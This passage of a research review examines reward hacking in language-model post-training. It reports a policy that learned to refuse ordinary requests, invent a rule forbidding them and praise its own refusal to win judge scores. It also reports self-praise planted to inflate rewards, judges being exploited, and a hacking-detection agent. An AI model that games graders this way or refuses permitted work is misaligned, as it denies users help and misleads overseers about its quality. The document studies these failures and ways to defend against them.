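Self-praise was the last planted bias to appear on both datasets, and it did the most damage. The HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A run that stopped at step 400 would have looked normal. Much of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a model as judge. One of the self-praising policies scored 2 points higher there than the policy trained without a planted bias.

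Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus, and compares early responses with late ones. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined the log one step at a time missed three of the six. Because every run contained hacking, the test could not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

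### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges might be harder to fool if they reasoned before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a "gold" judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

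Policies trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually got nearly perfect scores from their training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A larger judge only delayed it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies still exploited it.

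With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But the highest-scoring policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add text praising the refusal. All of the roughly 100 responses that the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behavior, but the judge still gave the policy high scores.

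The trick also worked on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, an outside benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares two responses. This policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. A similar policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on the same part and 86.2% on difficult general prompts. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well detect this trick. Policies trained from the two other starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

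The reasoning judges probably passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, because they had learned by imitating its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges by reinforcement learning alone, without this imitation, the policies fooled only the training judge. An evaluating judge is therefore a poor safeguard if the training judge has learned from it. Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses also did not predict the effect of training. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge about as closely (89.3) as the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics did (89.7), but training with them had opposite effects on the gold judge's scores.

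### A critic that looks for the failing criterion

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rubric with a second language model, the critic, which reads each response and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography. An outside validator then checks only that point. If the validator finds an error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models keep training against each other.

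The method follows from treating a response as correct only if it satisfies every criterion. With $R_c$ equal to 1 if criterion $c$ holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\prod_c R_c = \min_c R_c$$

so it is enough to check the criterion most likely to fail. Nobody has to write a complete list, but the critic has to be good at finding faults. In eight-sentence biographies by an untrained Qwen3-8B, about 35% of the claims were false, so even a random check would often have found an error. After training, only about 11% were false, and a random check would usually have missed them.

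On these biographies, the method did slightly better than checking every claim, with far fewer checks:

| Training method | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct (FactScore) | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic picks the claim | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

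The method is only slightly more accurate than checking every claim and produces slightly fewer correct claims, so its main benefit is that fewer claims need checking. The test also covered only 50 people. For code, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. Training this way on 2,000 problems gave an average score of 56.6 across several benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for ordinary test-based rewards on the full set of about 22,000.

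The method depends on continuing to train the critic and on the validator's verdicts. When Wu and colleagues stopped training the critic, the policy learned to write less to avoid the faults the critic checked for. Its share of correct claims was 0.825, about the same as with a trained critic (0.817), but it made only 17.8 correct claims per biography instead of 21.6. When they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

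The critic thus identifies what to check, but it still needs a reliable way to check it. Wikipedia can verify a birth date, and running a program can show whether it passes a test, but neither method can show whether an essay's argument is shallow. A critic of essays would therefore need another judge as its validator, with its own biases. Giving 0 for a single fault also encourages cautious answers. Wu and colleagues limited this by fixing the number of sentences, which is harder to do for a report or a conversation.

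### Feedback that locates the fault

A single number tells the policy that a long response was poor but not where it went wrong. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, address this for small interactive web applications, which users can request in a sentence and a model can build in many acceptable ways. Their training environment evaluates each application in stages:

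| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong output format or faulty source code | 0 |
| Valid code that fails at runtime | 0.1 |
| Works, but violates some of the rubric | Above 0.2, depending on the number and severity of faults |
| Works and satisfies the rubric | 1.0 |

The stages prevent an attractive design from compensating for a broken application. For each violation, the environment also identifies the code that probably caused it, such as the function that should respond to a click. In a response that scores below its group's average, the tokens in that code count three times as much in the GRPO update, and those in related code count 1.5 times as much. In a response that scores above average, the tokens outside the faulty code get slightly more weight, so that training reinforces the fault less than the rest.

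Jin and colleagues applied this to a model with 124 billion parameters that had already learned from example applications. Its pass rate on MiniAppBench rose by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%, and its score on another benchmark, ArtifactsBench, rose by 4.48 points to 76.19. These gains come from the whole reinforcement learning stage, so they don't measure the effect of locating faults alone.

The feedback is richer, but it isn't fully verified. The environment infers the application's behavior from its source code, so if a model misreads the code, the reward could be wrong and the correction misplaced. The environment could at least run the application to check. An essay's weakness may lie in what it omits or in how its parts fit together, which leaves no faulty passage to mark.

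### Panels of judges

If one judge has exploitable biases, a developer can take a majority vote of several. Three judges that each err independently 10% of the time produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. But if they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Language models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. In the standard formula for correlated measurements, $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth

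$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For nine judges to be worth two, $\rho$ must be about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.44 = 2.3, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Statistical methods can give less weight to judges that duplicate one another. One such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two of the near-empty responses that fool single judges. In another study, though, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither study used the panel as a reward in reinforcement learning. That would be a harder test, because training pushes a policy toward responses that exploit whatever weaknesses the judges share. The invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which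 are both OpenAI models, so a panel should at least include models from several developers.

Requiring every judge to agree that a response meets a criterion would make the reward harder to exploit than a majority vote, but it would produce more false negatives. It would also address only judge errors, not omissions from the rubric. The judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel came from three different companies, and they preferred the trained medical policy as long as they used the rubric. To find out what a rubric omits, a developer has to compare some responses without it, preferably with people reading them. Liu and colleagues discovered the fake refusals by reading the outputs, after two capable judges had rewarded them.

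## Whether training on closed questions improves open-ended writing

A developer could avoid biased judges and incomplete rubrics by rewarding a model only on closed-form questions. Solving hard mathematics problems requires planning, keeping track of conditions and detecting mistakes, and these skills should also help the model write a report on tram funding. If enough of this skill carries over, the training could improve answers that no program can check.

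Whether training on closed questions improves open-ended writing matters for a lot of everyday use. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* cites an OpenAI study in which writing made up about a quarter of ChatGPT use and 40% of work-related messages. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that when models are optimized for writing and no program checks the output, they tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, or "AI slop".

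### Writing tasks recast as choices

The reformulation paper, from Baidu, turns a writing task into a closed-form question. Suppose a user asks for a story about a bear. The training question contains this request and two stories in random order, one that someone preferred and one that they rejected. The policy reasons about which is better and puts A or B in a box, and a rule checker compares the letter with the answer key.

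The researchers took about 20,000 such pairs from existing preference datasets and dropped the questions the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Training on choices alone kept the policy's responses very short, since the policy only had to answer with a letter, so the researchers added some ordinary training with a reward model, at a tenth of the weight and on about 1,000 prompts. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The average covers seven benchmarks with different scales.

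| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative Writing v3 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 55.6 | 32.66 |
| Direct preference optimization on the same pairs | 17.9 | 58.3 | 33.77 |
| Reward model, prompts from the pairs | 21.5 | 63.8 | 33.85 |
| Reward model, general prompts | 28.8 | 69.5 | 37.47 |
| Choices, plus reward model on about 1,000 prompts from the pairs | 25.1 | 68.5 | 35.60 |
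| Choices, plus reward model on about 1,000 general prompts | 39.4 | 75.7 | 40.76 |

The main result is a gain of 3.29 points over training with a reward model on general prompts (40.76 versus 37.47). Both runs used the same number of training samples and the same compute. Nearly three-quarters of the gain comes from the two benchmarks in the table, which measure open-ended responses.

The last two rows suggest that the reward model does much more than keep responses from getting too short. Both runs used the same choice questions and differed only in the source of the other prompts, about 1,000 of them, yet their averages are 5.2 points apart, which is more than the gain over the reward model alone. The comparison doesn't include a run with those prompts and no choice questions, so it can't show how much the choice questions contributed. Direct preference optimization on the same pairs helped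 much less, but that run also lacked the extra prompts.

The results for other models are weaker. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 2.30 points higher than it did when trained with a reward model, but 80% of this gain came from two instruction-following tests whose constraints a program can largely check. Its creative writing score was only 1 point higher. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which does not reason at length before answering, gained 0.50 points on average and did worse on AlpacaEval. The researchers conclude that the method needs a model that already reasons well. They may be right, but the only strong evidence for better writing comes from the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

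### What a correct choice means

The checker compares letters without error, but the key only records which response a person or another model preferred. Choosing the "correct" one of the two bear stories therefore means matching the labeller's taste, whereas whether 391 is prime is a fact about the number.

Disagreement among annotators limits how much a policy can learn from an answer key. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally contested, each contractor would side with the majority about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A policy that always identified the majority's favorite would then miss about 16% of the keys that came from a single person, and could score higher only by learning that person's quirks. Dropping easy questions may make this worse, because the questions a capable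 model often gets "wrong" include mislabelled ones and pure matters of taste as well as hard ones.

If a model supplied the labels, the answer key contains its biases. For instance, if the labelling model tended to prefer longer responses, the policy could earn rewards by picking the longer one. But the policy doesn't write the options, so it can't lengthen them or add praise for itself. This is an advantage over using a judge to score the policy's own text. The drawback is that the policy practises evaluating stories, which may not improve its ability to write them.

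### Choice questions from ordinary text

Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, take the answer key from the text itself. They had GPT-5 remove a few consecutive steps of reasoning from a passage and write several wrong replacements. The policy has to pick the option that belongs in the gap. In one example, a textbook explains why a copper sulfate solution turns dark blue when ammonia is added. The missing step is

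$$\text{NH}_3 + \text{H}_2\text{O} \rightleftharpoons \text{NH}_4^+ + \text{OH}^-$$

One wrong option replaces OH⁻ with O²⁻. A policy could reject it by counting hydrogen atoms, without knowing anything about copper.

Lu and colleagues made about 700,000 multiple-choice questions that ask for a missing step, using sources that RLVR developers usually leave out, such as Olympiad proofs, textbook explanations and programming problems without tests. With three options, the policy mostly looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. With nine, it answered over 70% of the mathematics questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. When the researchers removed the options and had a model judge the policy's own replacement text, the policy failed every attempt on 83% of the mathematics questions, largely because it solved the whole problem instead of filling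 the gap.

The new questions helped models that had stopped improving on existing data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 71.7% on six mathematics benchmarks after 333 training steps. Another 156 steps on the same data lowered the average to 70.4%, while adding the new questions and training for 270 more steps instead raised it to 73.8%. The two runs had different numbers of extra steps, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with equal computing time. Most of the tests required the model to produce its own answer, so practice in choosing answers also helped the models produce them.

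That is encouraging for recasting tasks, but the tests covered mathematics, code, science and logic, and none measured the quality of an essay or a story. A second set of 180,000 questions, made mostly from web pages about computer security, raised a model's average on three security benchmarks by 4.4 points. More than three-quarters of that gain came from a single multiple-choice test.

The method also depends on each gap having one right answer. A chemical equation either fits the surrounding steps or doesn't. If GPT-5 removed a sentence from the bear story, the answer marked correct would be the author's original sentence, even though one of the "wrong" options might be funnier. Lu and colleagues suggest law and medicine as the next subjects. This seems plausible for passages that apply a rule to a case, but less so for passages that weigh competing considerations.

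### One recipe with different prompts and rewards

Neither method tests whether ordinary RLVR in mathematics makes a model better at conversation. Comparing an RLVR model with an RLHF model doesn't either, because they usually differ in both training prompts and rewards. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and rewards separately.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects, or chat requests such as "Could you recommend some affordable accommodations in Hong Kong?" A fixed rule checked the mathematics answers, and the small model verifier from *General-Reasoner* checked the answers to the web questions. The alternative was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored the whole response without using a reference answer.

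Every run used the same optimizer, no KL penalty, and 60 rounds of training with one response to each of 1,024 prompts. The table gives scores in percent. AIME is the average score on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, and HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns are win rates against answers from two versions of GPT-4, as judged by Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

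| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
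| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The table has no row for chat prompts with a checker, because those prompts have no reference answers.

On MATH500, training on chat did about as well as training on mathematics, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The difference was 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. On the harder AIME problems, the model trained on mathematics with a checker scored 14.3%, and the one trained on chat with a reward model scored 11.7%. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, chat training scored higher, by 15.7% to 13.5%. The three AIME exams have only 90 problems in total, so neither difference is good evidence of an advantage.

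The gap in conversation was large, and it depended on the prompts as well as the reward. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were web questions, but only 4.4 when they were mathematics problems, probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways that matter in everyday conversation. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. *General-Reasoner*'s own 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

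### How far to trust the gap in conversation

The judge strongly affects the size of this gap. Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checker | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web questions, checker | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

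Chat training scored higher than mathematics training with both judges, but its lead on AlpacaEval fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points when Gemini was the judge. Chat training has a built-in advantage on these benchmarks because its reward model had learned to predict preferences, and the benchmarks measure a judge's preferences. The chat-trained model also wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with about 440 for the checker-trained models. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because the AlpacaEval score corrects for length, and chat training still led by 14 points on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting. The study had no human evaluation.

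Yin and colleagues ran most configurations only once. They repeated one that mixed mathematics and chat prompts, and its two runs differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA. The conversation gap is much larger than 2.1 points. It also appeared with two smaller reward models, although all three came from the same family and were trained on the same preference data.

### What carried over from mathematics

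Training on mathematics with a checker still raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%. This gain was 45% as large as the gain from chat training, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large. Taken at face value, these results suggest that training on mathematics problems made the model much better at conversation.

The starting model explains much of this. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been tuned to follow instructions, and about 26% of its Arena-Hard responses hit the length limit, compared with only 3% after mathematics training. A model that learns to answer the question and then stop will win many more comparisons, regardless of what else it has learned.

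Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. Mathematics training with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%, while chat training raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. Very little carried over from mathematics to conversation, but the model had also gained only about 3 points on MATH500, so there wasn't much new skill to carry over. Still, the Llama result is the more relevant one for developers, who usually want to know what further training does for a model that can already hold a conversation.

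Chat prompts probably did not teach Qwen3 much mathematics either. Its MATH500 score rose from 71.6% to 77.2% after a single pass through the 5,000 chat prompts, which took only four rounds of training. The model probably already had most of the necessary ability and learned to use it more reliably.

Yin and colleagues argue that the gains reflect better reasoning, because mistakes in answer format were rare even before training. But they counted endless repetition and restated problems as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to finish its solutions. The trained models' lead also narrows with more attempts. On the 2026 exam, the untrained model solved 36.7% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, while the model trained on mathematics solved 30.0% and the one trained on chat solved 26.7%. The exam has 30 problems, so the larger of these gaps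 is three problems.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both slightly above the single-stage runs, though it had twice as much training. Its AlpacaEval score was 48.8%, well below the 61.2% from chat training alone. Reversing the order gave 80.4%, 80.2% and 52.2% on the same three benchmarks. Using the reward model on an even mixture of both kinds of prompts gave 78.6%, 76.6% and 54.0% without any extra training. No combination scored highest on all three benchmarks, but in each case adding chat prompts improved conversation far more than mathematics alone did, with little or no loss in mathematics.

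### Whether the checker's advantage is stability

If a learned reward does as well as a checker on most mathematics, developers have a less obvious reason to prefer the checker. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may recognize some aspects of correctness and good reasoning. In that case, the checker's main advantage may appear only later, once the policy has trained long enough to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

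These runs were too short to test this. Each scored 61,440 responses, a number the Baidu experiment, at 8,192 responses per round, passed in its eighth round. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards in mathematics because of what happened in long runs, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the true score also rose at first. When Yin and colleagues used the reward model on mathematics problems, accuracy on MATH500 was 79.2%, 79.0% and 78.8% after 5, 10 and 15 passes through the data. This could be the start of a decline, but the total drop is only two problems.

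A proper test would continue both mathematics runs for thousands of rounds, with the same starting model, problems and optimizer. The reward model would supply the reward in one run and the checker in the other. In the reward-model run, researchers would use the reference answers only to measure accuracy. If accuracy in that run peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the checker run showed no such decline, that would be good evidence that the checker's advantage is stability. If both runs leveled off at the same accuracy, its advantage would be mostly its low cost. The test would need problems hard enough to leave room for improvement, several seeds, and more than one family of reward models, since a result from one weak reward model would prove little.

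Progress can also stall in long training runs with a checker. Lu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 300 steps on checkable data. When an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model stalled, they found that only about a quarter of the 136,000 training questions still produced both right and wrong answers. This kind of failure is relatively harmless, because the policy has run out of useful questions and new ones restart its progress. More prompts may not help a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model if the same model scores the new answers.

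The equivalent test for writing has no reference answers, so people would have to judge quality by comparing responses from different stages of training without knowing which came first. If training against a reward model kept improving essays by that measure over a long run, that would be strong evidence that developers can train on writing directly. None of the experiments in this section included such a comparison.

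### The disagreement between Ord and Anthropic

If the largest models improve as fast at skills that are hard to check as at checkable ones, the lack of a checker may not hold them back much. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, by Claude developer Anthropic, stated that every capability the company could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve".

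Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, is more doubtful about what such measurements capture. Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed him in July. According to the published summary, Ord thinks models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers "may be getting vaguer and harder to falsify" rather than more accurate. He compares those answers to persuasive essays, because developers optimize models to give responses users find convincing. He also says it isn't clear that AI can recognize which mathematical statements are interesting enough to prove, an ability he distinguishes from proving them.

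Anthropic's evidence consists of three measurements:

- **Open-ended tasks.** Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes.
- **Code quality.** Many employees thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree.
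- **Research decisions.** At 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic asked models what to do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

These are large improvements, but they don't answer Ord's objection, since a Claude model judged two of the three and the third rests on impressions. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that when researchers thought they had made a good decision, models proposed a better one only 20% of the time. "Open-ended" also has a different meaning here. In Anthropic's example, Claude had to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody told it how, but anyone could check whether the jobs stopped crashing, and there is no such test for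 an essay.

Even if the two kinds of skill follow the same curve, this wouldn't show that training on checkable questions improves uncheckable skills. Companies also use human preferences, rubrics and larger models, and any of these could raise both. Wiblin calls the size of the spillover from RLVR to uncheckable work one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AI. He notes that AI companies may know the answer from their own experiments but haven't published it. He also points out that it is unclear what it means for a model to get 20% better at well-defined tasks and only 10% better at messy ones, because the two have no common scale.

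A post on the forum LessWrong, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, contrasts the best models' impressive engineering with their often poor attempts at original research. The usual explanation is that RLVR favors tasks where good and bad results are easy to tell apart. The post suggests that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of what current models can and can't do. If so, RLVR may eventually work on some tasks that now seem out of its reach.

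Ord's suspicion can be tested. Experts could read older and newer models' answers to the same questions, without knowing which model wrote which, and mark every claim that could turn out to be false. "Fares will cover 40% of the tram's running costs" is such a claim, but "fares will make an important contribution" is hardly one. If the newer answers contain as many of these claims and more of them are right, the answers have become more accurate. If a larger share is right only because the answers contain fewer such claims, Ord's explanation fits better.
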